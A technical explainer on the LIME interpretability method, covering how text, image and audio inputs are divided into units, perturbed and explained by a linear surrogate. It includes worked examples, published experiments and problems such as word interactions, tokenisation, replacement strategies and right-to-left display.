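# LIME for text, images and audio: how inputs are divided, perturbed and explained

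## What LIME does and what each kind of data must supply

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains individual predictions of a machine-learning classifier. It hides parts of the input, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a linear model to the results. The model's weights are the explanation. They show which words of a review, or which regions of a photograph, pushed the output up or down, and by how much. LIME is "model-agnostic" because it needs only the classifier's outputs, so it can explain a neural network as readily as a random forest. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* and applied it to text and images. Other researchers later applied it to audio. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME's many variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers that had cited the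 original by January 2025.

LIME was motivated by the problem that accuracy on held-out data can mislead. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier relied on a shortcut that would fail on text from elsewhere, which could not be seen from its accuracy.

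### From an input to a list of coefficients

Classifiers rarely use features that a person could read. A text classifier may turn each word into a long list of numbers, and an image classifier takes three colour values for every pixel. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore separate these features from an *interpretable representation*, which consists of a list of units and a binary vector. The units are parts of the input that a person can recognise. The vector records which units are present, so it is all ones for the original input. In text, a unit is usually a word. In an image, it is a superpixel, a patch of neighbouring pixels of similar colour that a segmentation algorithm finds.

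The procedure then has seven steps.

1. Divide the input into *d* units.
2. Draw masks. A mask is a vector of *d* zeros and ones, with 1 for a unit to keep and 0 for a unit to hide. Both the number of hidden units and their identity vary at random.
3. Build a perturbed copy for each mask, a real text or image in which some fill takes the place of every hidden unit. The fill may be a grey patch or, for a deleted word, nothing at all.
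4. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score for the class in question.
5. Give each copy a proximity weight, larger the closer the copy is to the original.
6. Fit a surrogate, a linear model that predicts the score from the mask, using at most *K* units.
7. Show the user the units with the largest coefficients. A positive coefficient counts towards the class, a negative one against it.

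*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) points out that the regression in step 6 runs on the masks, not the image itself. The explanation therefore can't include anything the masks don't represent, such as the sepia tint of a whole photograph.

In symbols, let $x$ be the original input, $z$ a mask, $x_z$ the perturbed copy built from it, and $f$ the classifier's score for the class under study. Let $G$ be a family of simple models, such as linear models or short decision trees. The explanation is the model

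$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g).$$

Here $g$ is a candidate surrogate, which takes a mask and returns a predicted score. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces $f$ near $x$, and the function $\pi_x$ defines what counts as near by assigning the proximity weights. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ measures complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. A good explanation must keep both terms low, because a surrogate with thousands of weights may be faithful but unreadable.

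For a linear surrogate $g(z)=w_0+\sum_j w_j z_j$, where $w_j$ is the coefficient of unit $j$ and $w_0$ an intercept, the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over the set $Z$ of drawn masks:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{z\in Z}\pi_x(x_z)\,\bigl(f(x_z)-g(z)\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(x_z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,x_z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

$D$ is a distance between the original and the perturbed copy, and $\sigma$ is the bandwidth. When $\sigma$ is small, the weights fall quickly with distance, so only lightly perturbed copies have much influence on the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues limit the surrogate to at most $K$ non-zero coefficients by setting $\Omega(g)$ to zero for surrogates within that limit and to infinity for all others.

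Finding the best $K$ units exactly would take too long, so the 2016 paper's method approximates. The Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, selects the units, and least squares then fits their weights. By default, the released LIME package instead fits the weights with ridge regression, which shrinks them all a little, and if the user asks for six units or fewer, it selects them by adding one at a time. Most of the running time goes to querying the classifier. In 2016, an explanation from 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for Google's Inception image network.

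### Three words by hand

In a simple example, a text has three units, "film", "not" and "good". The classifier's score for positive sentiment is 0.9 when "good" appears without "not", 0.2 when both appear, and 0.5 otherwise. The three units allow eight masks, which all have the same weight, and the surrogate uses every unit. Since "film" never changes the score, the eight masks reduce to four cases that each occur twice.

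| "not" | "good" | Classifier's score | Surrogate's prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | 0.5 | 0.675 | −0.175 |
| kept | hidden | 0.5 | 0.325 | +0.175 |
| hidden | kept | 0.9 | 0.725 | +0.175 |
| kept | kept | 0.2 | 0.375 | −0.175 |

Because every combination occurs equally often, the coefficient of a unit is the mean score with the unit kept minus the mean score with it hidden. This gives 0.35 − 0.70 = −0.35 for "not", 0.55 − 0.50 = +0.05 for "good" and 0 for "film". The intercept is 0.675. The squared errors in the table add up to 0.1225, and the squared deviations of the four scores from their mean of 0.525 add up to 0.2475. R², the share of the variation that the surrogate reproduces, is therefore 1 − 0.1225/0.2475, or about 0.5.

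The word "good" raises the score by 0.4 when "not" is absent and lowers it by 0.3 when "not" is present. Its coefficient of +0.05 is the average of these two effects, so a user who reads these coefficients will wrongly conclude that "good" hardly matters. The −0.35 for "not" is also an average, of 0 when "good" is absent and −0.7 when it is present. An extra term worth −0.7 whenever both words are present would let the model reproduce all eight scores exactly (with 0.5 as the intercept, +0.4 for "good" and 0 for "not"), but a linear surrogate cannot include such a term.

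Proximity weights change the coefficients but don't solve the problem. As the bandwidth shrinks until only the original text and the three copies with one word missing influence the fit, the coefficients approach −0.7 for "not" and −0.3 for "good", because hiding "not" raises the score from 0.2 to 0.9 and hiding "good" raises it to 0.5. "Good" now counts against a positive review. Both sets of coefficients are correct least-squares solutions, but they weight the samples differently.

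Trained networks have the same problem. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, showed LIME explanations of a sentiment network's predictions for two sentences, one containing "not bad" and the other "not good". "Not" had a positive weight in the first, and a reader who assumed the same for the second would have guessed wrong. They proposed replacing weights with rules, for example that if "not" and "bad" both occur, the network predicts "positive" with a probability of at least 0.95. Others keep the weights or importance scores and change the surrogate. Most work on improving LIME has focused on the surrogate, according to *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026). There is some direct evidence that changing it helps for audio. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, compared linear surrogates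 with random forests on five tasks where they knew when the target sound occurred. The forests located it best on all five, though every surrogate was close to perfect on one task, spotting the word "little" in speech. The researchers suspect that segments interact in ways a linear model cannot represent.

LIME's linear surrogate is better at identifying which words a classifier used than at showing how it combined them. In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) ran LIME on a hand-written rule that labels a text positive if it contains "good", or both "not" and "bad". LIME gave "not" and "bad" the same positive coefficient, "good" a larger one, and the remaining words coefficients near zero. This agrees with the theory in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, where Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) derived a formula for the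 coefficients when the number of perturbed copies is large, and used it to show that the coefficients are meaningful for linear classifiers and simple decision trees.

The LIME package returns R² with each explanation, so a user can see when the fit is poor. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) computes this measure of local fidelity for every image and uses it to interpret each LIME map. An R² of 0.5, as in the three-word example, is a reason to be cautious about the coefficients. A high R² shows only that the surrogate matches the classifier on the perturbed copies, which may not resemble real inputs.

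### What the data type decides

The formulas above are not specific to words or pixels. Accordingly, *bLIMEy* ("build LIME yourself"), by Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), treats LIME as one combination of three interchangeable modules: an interpretable representation, a way of sampling data around the input, and a way of generating the explanation from the sample. They argue that people wrongly equate this one combination with surrogate explanation in general. Changing the third module can change even the form of the explanation. On a toy dataset with a winding boundary between two classes, a decision tree followed the boundary where a linear surrogate cut across it, and the tree produced if-then conditions instead of the linear model's weights.

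The modules are separate in code, but a choice in one restricts the others. An explainer can sample the raw values in a table of numbers directly, but it has to sample text and images through masks, because a random string of characters or grid of pixels would be meaningless. Sokol and colleagues also want each mask to correspond to exactly one perturbed copy, so that turning masks back into data adds no randomness. Words and superpixels meet this condition once the fill is fixed, but numerical columns cut into ranges do not, because a range such as "between 2 and 7" covers many numbers and LIME has to draw one at random.

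Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, argue that the interpretable representation defines the question that an explanation answers. With words as units, the question is how the score changes when a word is removed. LIME can remove the word because a text classifier accepts input of any length. An image classifier cannot handle missing pixels, so LIME can only cover a region with something else. The question then becomes how the score changes when, say, grey replaces a dog's ear, although the coefficient looks the same as one for a removed word.

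Before LIME can run on text, images or sound, the user or the software must choose how to divide the input into units, what to put in place of a removed unit, how to draw the masks, how to measure distance from the original input, and how to display the explanation.

| Choice | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A word, with all its occurrences together or each position separately | A superpixel | A stretch of time, a band of frequencies, a block of both, or a separated source such as vocals or drums |
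| Fill | Nothing, or a placeholder word | Grey, the region's mean colour, or another fixed colour | Silence or noise |
| Masks | A random number of words to delete, then a random choice of words | Each region kept or hidden independently | Random segments or sources; in Bolaños and colleagues, runs of neighbouring segments |
| Distance | Cosine | Euclidean in the 2016 paper, cosine in the package | Bolaños and colleagues saw no effect from the weights and left them out |
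| Display | Highlighted words and a bar chart | Highlighted regions, often with the rest in grey | A curve of importance over time, or a sound to play back |

Each of these entries affects the explanation. Deleting words can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad", and *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses this example to object that the classifier never trained on such text. The classifier's score for it may mean little, but LIME still fits the surrogate to that score. For audio, Bolaños and colleagues found that the best fill varied with the task. Noise gave better explanations for a model that counts drum hits, and silence gave better ones for a model that detects speech, music and dogs. They suspect that the best fill depends on the classifier. The mask settings also determine how much of the input each copy loses. The image study *Non-identifiability of Explanations* makes 1,200 copies per image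 and keeps each region with probability 0.7, so the average copy loses 30% of its regions, compared with half at a probability of 0.5.

Displaying the explanation comes last and gets the least attention, although Knab and colleagues count it as a full step of the method. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) deals with LIME and SHAP output for languages written from right to left, where the display can be jumbled even when the coefficients are sound.

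### The experiments that made the method known

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on classifiers whose important words they already knew. They trained two interpretable classifiers, a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree, on Amazon-style product reviews (2,000 of books and 2,000 of DVDs), and restricted both to using at most ten words per prediction. Those words formed the gold set. LIME could select ten words per review, and with 15,000 perturbed copies it recovered more than 90% of the gold set on average, for both classifiers and both kinds of review. A greedy method that removed the most influential word at each step did much worse on the decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

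The 2016 test favoured LIME. The classifiers' features were words, so LIME's units matched what the models used, and recall does not penalize a wrong sign or order. The cap of ten words per prediction probably also made the task easier than it is for an ordinary classifier. Results on other text have been mixed. Lopardo and Garreau found LIME good at picking out the most important words of logistic models on restaurant, Yelp and film reviews. But *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021), which compared methods on clinical notes, found only two words, "intubated" and "unrespons", common to LIME's list and the list of words that drove a logistic regression. SHAP, a related method based on Shapley values from game theory, matched the true list almost completely.

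Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people, using the flawed newsgroup classifier and a second version trained without many of the misleading words. The flawed one scored higher on newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on a new collection of web pages about religion (57.3% against 69.0%). Crowd workers with no training in machine learning compared explanations from the two and were good at telling which would do better in the real world, even though that classifier had the lower newsgroup score. They did best when LIME was combined with a procedure that selects a few varied predictions to explain. Other workers marked words that the flawed classifier should ignore. After three rounds of deleting words and retraining, each taking under four minutes, its accuracy on the religion pages had clearly improved.

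In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions for ten new photographs to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations that highlighted patches of snow. After that, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

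The change is large, but the study's design cannot show how much of it LIME caused, because the same students answered the same questions twice about the same pictures, and no comparison group took a second look without LIME's explanations. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey that found later user studies often gave inconsistent results on trust, understanding and task performance. Snow is also an easy cue to see and name. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues that users did not know about in advance. The explanation methods they tested failed to reveal these cues, especially ones like a slight blur of the background. Feature attribution methods, the family that includes LIME, sometimes indicated that a model depended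 on the cue when it did not.

A highlighted patch of snow is thus weaker evidence than it seems that a classifier relies on snow. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of pictures: one with a watermark mostly on the dogs, one with the watermark equally common on both, and one with no watermark. Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in test pictures whichever set the network was trained on. LIME was not one of the five, and it may be less likely to highlight a shape just because it is conspicuous, since it measures how the output changes when a region is removed. The wolf study also had other evidence that the classifier relied on the background. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal's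 colour, position or pose.

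## Text: choosing words, phrases or sentences as units and deleting them

LIME usually hides a word by deleting it from the text. The explanation can show different things depending on how the software finds the words and whether it treats a repeated word as one unit or several.

### Splitting a text into words

By default, the LIME package splits a text at every character that is not a letter, a digit or an underscore, and each distinct word becomes a unit. The review "The plot is not good but the cast is good." has ten words but only eight units, because "is" and "good" both occur twice. "The" and "the" are different units because the code is case-sensitive. When a mask hides "good", the package deletes both occurrences and joins the rest, so the classifier receives "The plot is not but the cast is ."

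Spaces and punctuation stay in every perturbed copy and never become units. A sentiment classifier may rely on exclamation marks or emoji, but a default explanation cannot give them a coefficient, and whatever they add to the score goes into the intercept. Apostrophes also split words, so "Don't" becomes "Don" and "t". The same unit "t" also covers "isn't" and "can't", so one coefficient may represent part of every contracted negation in a review.

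A word's coefficient estimates how much deleting the word will change the score. In an example from the LIME repository, a random forest gives a newsgroup post a probability of 0.57 for atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both should leave 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the forest's actual output was close to that. This check takes one extra query, and a user can run it on any explanation.

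### All occurrences together or each position separately

The package's "bow" option (for "bag of words") is on by default. With it off, every position in the text becomes its own unit, which makes ten units in the example, and LIME replaces each hidden word with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ". The LIME documentation recommends turning it off only for classifiers that use word order, for instance through pairs of adjacent words, or when the units are single characters. Other implementations offer a similar choice. The Python library ELI5 has a setting for position-dependent explanations, and the R package lime removes repeated words one by one or all at once, depending on whether the model uses word location.

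Turning the option off changes both the units and what replaces removed text. A user who wants to change only the units can set the placeholder to an empty string, so that the code deletes single positions.

The default version gives the two uses of "good" in the example one coefficient for their joint effect, although one is negated and the other is not. The positional version can give the first "good" a negative coefficient and the second a positive one, but it has more coefficients to estimate from the same number of copies, so each is noisier. It can also make a repeated word look less important than it is. If a classifier depends only on whether "good" occurs, hiding one of the two occurrences does not change the prediction while the other is present, so the word's effect is split between the two positions.

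Neither version tests word order directly, because no mask moves a word. A classifier that distinguishes "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog" gets the same kind of explanation as one that does not. Deletion can also create word pairs that were not in the original text. Deleting "very" from "not very good" leaves "not good", and a classifier that uses adjacent pairs responds to this new pair. The placeholder keeps "not" and "good" apart, but it isn't neutral for every classifier. A bag-of-words model usually ignores "UNKWORDZ" if the word was not in its training data, while a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) breaks it into fragments and processes them like any other text.

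ferret, a library for explaining transformers, therefore replaces "UNKWORDZ" with the model's own mask token, a symbol that many such models saw in training wherever a word was missing. A comment in its code warns that masking and removing tokens give different results. The same function offers removal as a setting but does not implement it, because the sampling can produce an empty text.

### What the coefficients mean for a linear classifier

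Deleting a word can also change the values of the words that stay. Many text classifiers use TF-IDF features, which measure how frequent a word is in a text and how rare it is elsewhere. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* uses this version:

$$\phi_j=\frac{m_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k m_k^2 v_k^2}},\qquad v_j=\log\frac{N+1}{N_j+1}+1.$$

Here $m_j$ is the number of times word $j$ occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of documents in the collection, and $N_j$ is the number that contain word $j$. A word that occurs in every document has $v_j=1$, and rarer words have larger values. The denominator scales the vector of values to length 1, so that long texts do not get larger values than short ones.

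If a text's word values are scaled so that its vector has length 1, deleting a word raises the values of the remaining words, because each is divided by a smaller total length. In a text of four equally weighted words, each has the value $1/\sqrt{4}=0.5$. The value for each remaining word rises to 0.58 after one deletion, 0.71 after two and 1 after three. If a classifier gives positive weight to "good" and none to other words, its score therefore rises as LIME deletes the other words and keeps "good".

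Suppose the classifier is linear and gives word $j$ the weight $\lambda_j$, so its score is $\sum_j \lambda_j\phi_j$. If deletion left the other values alone, the LIME coefficient of word $j$ would simply be $\lambda_j\phi_j$. Because of the rescaling it is instead

$$\beta_j\approx 1.36\,\lambda_j\,\phi_j,$$

where $\phi_j$ is the word's TF-IDF value in the original text. The result assumes many perturbed copies, equal proximity weights, and a text with many distinct words, none of which dominates the denominator.

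The constant comes from two averages. When LIME keeps word $j$, the deleted words account on average for a third of the sum under the square root, so deleting them raises the value of word $j$ by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-1/3}\approx1.22$. When it keeps two particular words, the average share is a quarter and the factor is about 1.15. The formula for the coefficient combines the two factors as 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15 = 1.36.

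Inserting the average share into the square root is an approximation. For a long text of equally weighted words, averaging the factor itself gives 4/3 and 6/5, and the constant becomes 1.6. The package's default proximity weights favour copies with few deletions, where the rescaling is weaker, and the same calculation with those weights gives about 1.3. This probably explains why the formula matched LIME's output very well in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, whose experiments used the default weights although its derivation assumed equal ones.

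The exact constant matters little for reading an explanation, because it is the same for every word and leaves their order unchanged. The factor $\phi_j$ matters more, because it gives the same word with the same classifier weight a smaller coefficient in a long review than in a short one. Coefficients from different texts therefore can't be compared as if they were the classifier's weights. Under the theory, words with zero weight also get coefficients near zero, since the rescaling effect of any one word is small in a long text. In a text of four words, the effect is large enough that a zero-weight word can get a visible coefficient.

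Neural classifiers couple words in a similar way. An attention layer gives the positions in a text weights that sum to one, so changing one position alters the weights of the others. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived an explicit formula for LIME's coefficients on a network with a single attention layer. They also compared seven explanations of a sentiment prediction for one text. The word "questionable" was highly significant in all seven, but only LIME and one gradient-based method showed that it counted against a positive prediction. In the two explanations built from attention weights, "popular" ranked highest. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a word raises or lowers the score.

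### Phrases as units

Single words are a poor choice of unit when their effect depends on being together. For a rule that outputs 1 only if $p$ particular words are all present, the theory gives each of those words a coefficient of about

$$\frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

in a long text with equal proximity weights. One word alone gets 1, two words get 0.5 each, and three words get 0.3 each. LIME's coefficients are also additive: the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. Together these facts give the coefficients for more complex rules. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* considers a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". Here "food" gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the other two get 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each. The order is right, but a reader who sees two values of 0.2 cannot tell that each word is useless without the other.

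A larger unit removes this ambiguity. In the earlier three-word example, the classifier's score was 0.9 when "good" appeared without "not", 0.2 when both appeared, and 0.5 otherwise. If "not good" is one unit and "film" is the other, there are four masks. The score is 0.2 when "not good" is present and 0.5 when it is hidden, whether or not "film" is hidden. The coefficient of "not good" is therefore 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, that of "film" is 0, and the surrogate fits every score exactly. With separate words, the coefficients were −0.35 for "not" and +0.05 for "good", and R² was about 0.5.

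The two separate coefficients also add up to −0.3. With two words and equally weighted masks, their sum always matches the larger unit's coefficient, because both equal the score with the two words present minus the score with both absent. Using the larger unit gives the same total without the misleading +0.05.

The surrogate now fits perfectly, but LIME no longer creates a copy in which "good" appears without "not", so the explanation can't show that "good" alone would raise the score to 0.9. R² rose because the surrogate had fewer cases to reproduce. If the whole text were one unit, R² would always be 1, but the explanation couldn't show how any part of it affected the score. Local fidelity is therefore a poor way to choose between small and large units.

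Sokol and Flach recommend groups of neighbouring words as a simple improvement on single words, because such groups capture some dependencies between words. They also allow units made of word stems or of words that are not adjacent. "About" and "everything" could then form one unit even at opposite ends of a review, but someone would have to suspect already that the classifier combined them.

### Subword tokens and scripts without spaces

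Transformer tokenizers split text into subword tokens, which may be common words or fragments of rarer ones. A tokenizer might split "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able". LIME always deletes these fragments together if its units are whole words, but with subword units it can delete only "un", leaving "watchable", which has the opposite meaning. Subword units match the model's input more closely, but there are more of them to score, and a coefficient for "able" means little to most readers.

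The LIME package lets users replace its splitting rule with their own tokenizer. The code then looks for every token in the original text and stops with an error if any is missing. This rules out tokenizers that add marks to fragments, such as the "##" that BERT's tokenizer puts before the continuation of a word, unless the user strips the marks first. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text* passes the model's tokenizer to LIME in this way. ferret avoids the search by writing the text as a string of token numbers separated by spaces, which LIME splits as if each number were a word.

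The default rule works badly for scripts that do not separate words with spaces. The Chinese sentence "这部电影不好看" ("this film isn't good") has no spaces, so LIME treats all seven characters as one unit. In a longer review, LIME would score each stretch of text between punctuation marks as a whole. Hindi puts spaces between words, but Python does not count its vowel signs as letters, so LIME cuts "हिन्दी" ("Hindi") into three bare consonants and treats the signs as punctuation, which it never removes.

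The R version, lime, splits text with the stringi library's word-boundary rules, which use dictionaries to find words in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. The R and Python versions can therefore split the same sentence into quite different units. A Python user can get sensible units by supplying a word segmenter for the language.

### Sentences and phrases in long texts

Using words as units for a long input, such as a 400-word article, can require hundreds of queries to a language model, and each query may cost money. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduces MExGen, a framework for long inputs. MExGen scores parts of a given text to explain a summary or answer that a model has written from it.

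MExGen can divide the input into paragraphs, sentences, phrases or words. It finds sentences and words with spaCy, a language-processing library. To find phrases, it cuts spaCy's parse of the sentence, a tree that shows which words depend on which, into branches until no phrase exceeds a maximum length. It then merges some phrases that are too short. Users can exclude parts they do not want to score, such as punctuation, the question in a question-answering prompt, or a fixed label like "Context:".

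MExGen starts with large units and divides only some of them further. For an article of 20 sentences, it first scores each sentence, then might divide the three most important ones into five phrases each and keep the other 17 whole. The second round then has 32 units, compared with 100 if every sentence were divided this way. The user can choose which sentences to divide, or stop after the first round.

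C-LIME, MExGen's version of LIME, also bases the number of perturbed copies on the number of units, for example ten copies per unit, and hides only a few units in each copy. At ten copies per unit, the two rounds would take 200 and 320 queries, while LIME's default for text is 5,000 regardless of length.

A generative model returns text, but the surrogate has to predict a number. If the model's token probabilities are available, MExGen measures how likely the original output remains when the input is perturbed by averaging the log probabilities of that output's tokens. If only text is available, MExGen has the model generate a new output from each perturbed input and measures how similar it is to the original. One such measure, BERTScore, compares the two texts using a language model's internal representations of their words.

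Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the framework with three models on two news-summary datasets, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and one question-answering dataset, SQuAD. They hid units from most to least important according to the explanation, up to 20% of the input's tokens, and measured how much the output changed. A larger area under the resulting curve means the explanation found parts with more influence on the output. L-SHAP is a version of SHAP that perturbs only neighbouring units together, "leave-one-out" hides one unit at a time, and PartitionSHAP is the SHAP library's default method for text.

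| Data and model | C-LIME | PartitionSHAP | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | 14.7 | 10.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 20.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBart | 13.5 | 9.7 | 14.7 | 13.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 |

C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP in every row of the table, but the margin was large only for DistilBart, the smallest of the models. L-SHAP tied with C-LIME in the first row and beat it in the third, so the table does not quite support the claim by Monteiro Paes and colleagues that C-LIME consistently outperformed all the other methods. Even leave-one-out, the simplest method, did better than PartitionSHAP in three of the five rows.

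These results are weak evidence about the choice of units because PartitionSHAP groups tokens in its own way, so the comparison changes both the units and the algorithm. In a comparison with the LIME implementation in Captum, another explanation library, both methods used the same sentences and phrases. C-LIME did better there too, on DistilBart's XSUM summaries, so that advantage must come from how it samples and fits. The test also favours methods that resemble it, since it hides units and measures the change with the same score used to fit the explanations. The ranking partly held when the score changed, though, since on XSUM and SQuAD, C-LIME explanations based on BERTScore could still beat PartitionSHAP when the test used log probabilities.

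The researchers also surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company about explanations of XSUM summaries. Significantly more participants thought C-LIME explained the model's output better than L-SHAP did, and they preferred it. Preferences did not differ significantly between explanations by sentence and explanations that mixed sentences with phrases. The mixed version takes more queries, so sentences may be enough for news summaries of this kind. However, the survey measured what people liked, not whether finer units helped them find a model's mistakes.

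### Displaying explanations in right-to-left languages

LIME can draw its bar chart with Matplotlib, a Python plotting library. Until recently, Matplotlib drew Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu letters in the wrong direction. It also failed to join the letters in Arabic, Persian and Urdu, where a letter's shape depends on its neighbours. As a result, the words beside the bars were often illegible.

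*When Explanations Cannot Be Read* reports how severe the problem is. The researchers trained classifiers for hate speech or offensive language in the four languages and collected 200 important words or word pairs per language from the explanations. They drew each one as it would appear as a label in a plot, read it back with text-recognition software, and counted the wrong, missing and extra characters relative to the length of the original. An error rate of 0 means the software recovered the label exactly, and a rate near 1 means it recovered almost none of it.

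The researchers tested Matplotlib without changes and with a common workaround, which joins and reorders the letters before Matplotlib draws them. They also tested their own package, SHAP-RTL, which draws the labels separately and places them on the plot as images. The recognition software also makes mistakes, so the last column shows its error rate on correctly drawn labels at a larger size.

| Language | Matplotlib 3.10.8 | 3.10.8 with workaround | Matplotlib 3.11.0 | 3.11.0 with workaround | SHAP-RTL | Large, correct label |
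|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 | 0.013 | 0.021 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 | 0.136 | 0.236 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 | 0.361 | 0.374 |

Version 3.11.0, released in June 2026, largely fixed the problem. It also broke the workaround, because the library now reorders letters that the workaround has already reordered. After the upgrade, programs that used the workaround to produce readable Arabic labels produce jumbled ones without an error message. The workaround never helped with Urdu, because it replaces letters with special joined characters that the Urdu font in the test does not contain.

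The test probably understates the difficulty for Urdu because it gave every method a suitable font. Matplotlib does not choose a font by language, so unless it is configured, it draws Urdu in a style that Urdu readers do not normally use. SHAP-RTL chooses the font, but its labels are images, which screen readers and text searches can't use. Neither setting the font nor using SHAP-RTL helps with subword units, because a fragment of an Arabic-script word has no correct form on its own.

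The study measured only Matplotlib charts. It did not test human readers or measure the LIME package's web page display, in which the browser draws the text. Both Matplotlib 3.11.0 and SHAP-RTL still lay out the chart from left to right, with the labels on the side that a reader of Arabic or Urdu reaches last.

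## Text: replacing words instead of deleting them

Deleting words at random leaves text that hardly anyone would write, and several groups of researchers argue that a classifier's scores on it can be misleading. They instead replace words with a placeholder, a word that a language model predicts, or a rewritten passage.

### The case against broken text

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, describe a sentiment classifier that labels any ungrammatical text negative. It correctly labels "It 's a masterpiece." positive. Deleting "masterpiece" leaves "It 's a .", which the classifier labels negative, but it would do the same after any other deletion that breaks the grammar. Many words in a positive review therefore look important whether or not they express sentiment. Most deletions from a negative review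 don't change the label.

Their classifier is hypothetical, but small defects can change a real classifier's output too. In an example from *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020), a classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, which normally fills unused space in the input, lowered the probability to 0.890 and the odds from about 47 to 1 to about 8 to 1.

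The simplest reply is that software can actually remove a word, which Sokol and Flach count as an advantage of text over images. For a classifier that only counts words, grammar doesn't matter, and a fragment is much like any other short text. The objection is stronger for transformers and other classifiers that respond to word order.

One common objection to deleting words is weak. It is that the score might fall because the resulting input is strange, not because the word is missing. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, answer that this ambiguity doesn't arise with a single trained classifier, because removing the word changed the input, and the changed input changed the score.

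Their own objection is that people take an explanation to show what the classifier learned from its training data, but on inputs unlike any in that data, the output also depends on chance factors such as the network's random starting weights. Suppose a network learns the sentiment of single words, and an explanation replaces each word with a mask token that never had a label in training. A word's importance is then its own score minus the mask token's score. Two networks that learned the words' sentiment equally well could score the mask token differently, and so give different explanations for the same word.

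### Mask tokens and attention masks

Hase and colleagues measured how much five ways of removing tokens disturb a classifier. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used transformers, ten times each on two datasets: SNLI, which contains sentence pairs labeled by whether one follows from the other, and SST-2, which contains sentences from film reviews. They then removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens by each method and compared accuracy. They treated a smaller loss of accuracy as evidence that the inputs were less off-distribution.

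The mask token and the attention mask did best. An attention mask leaves the token in place but stops the rest of the network from using it. Deletion lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 by up to 4.72 percentage points more than the attention mask did. Replacing tokens with a vector of zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token did.

Kim and colleagues had ruled out the mask token without testing it, because it never appears while the classifier is being trained on its task. It probably did well because it was already part of BERT and RoBERTa's pretraining. Many classifiers have no such token, and an attention mask requires access to the network's internals, so both options limit which classifiers LIME can explain.

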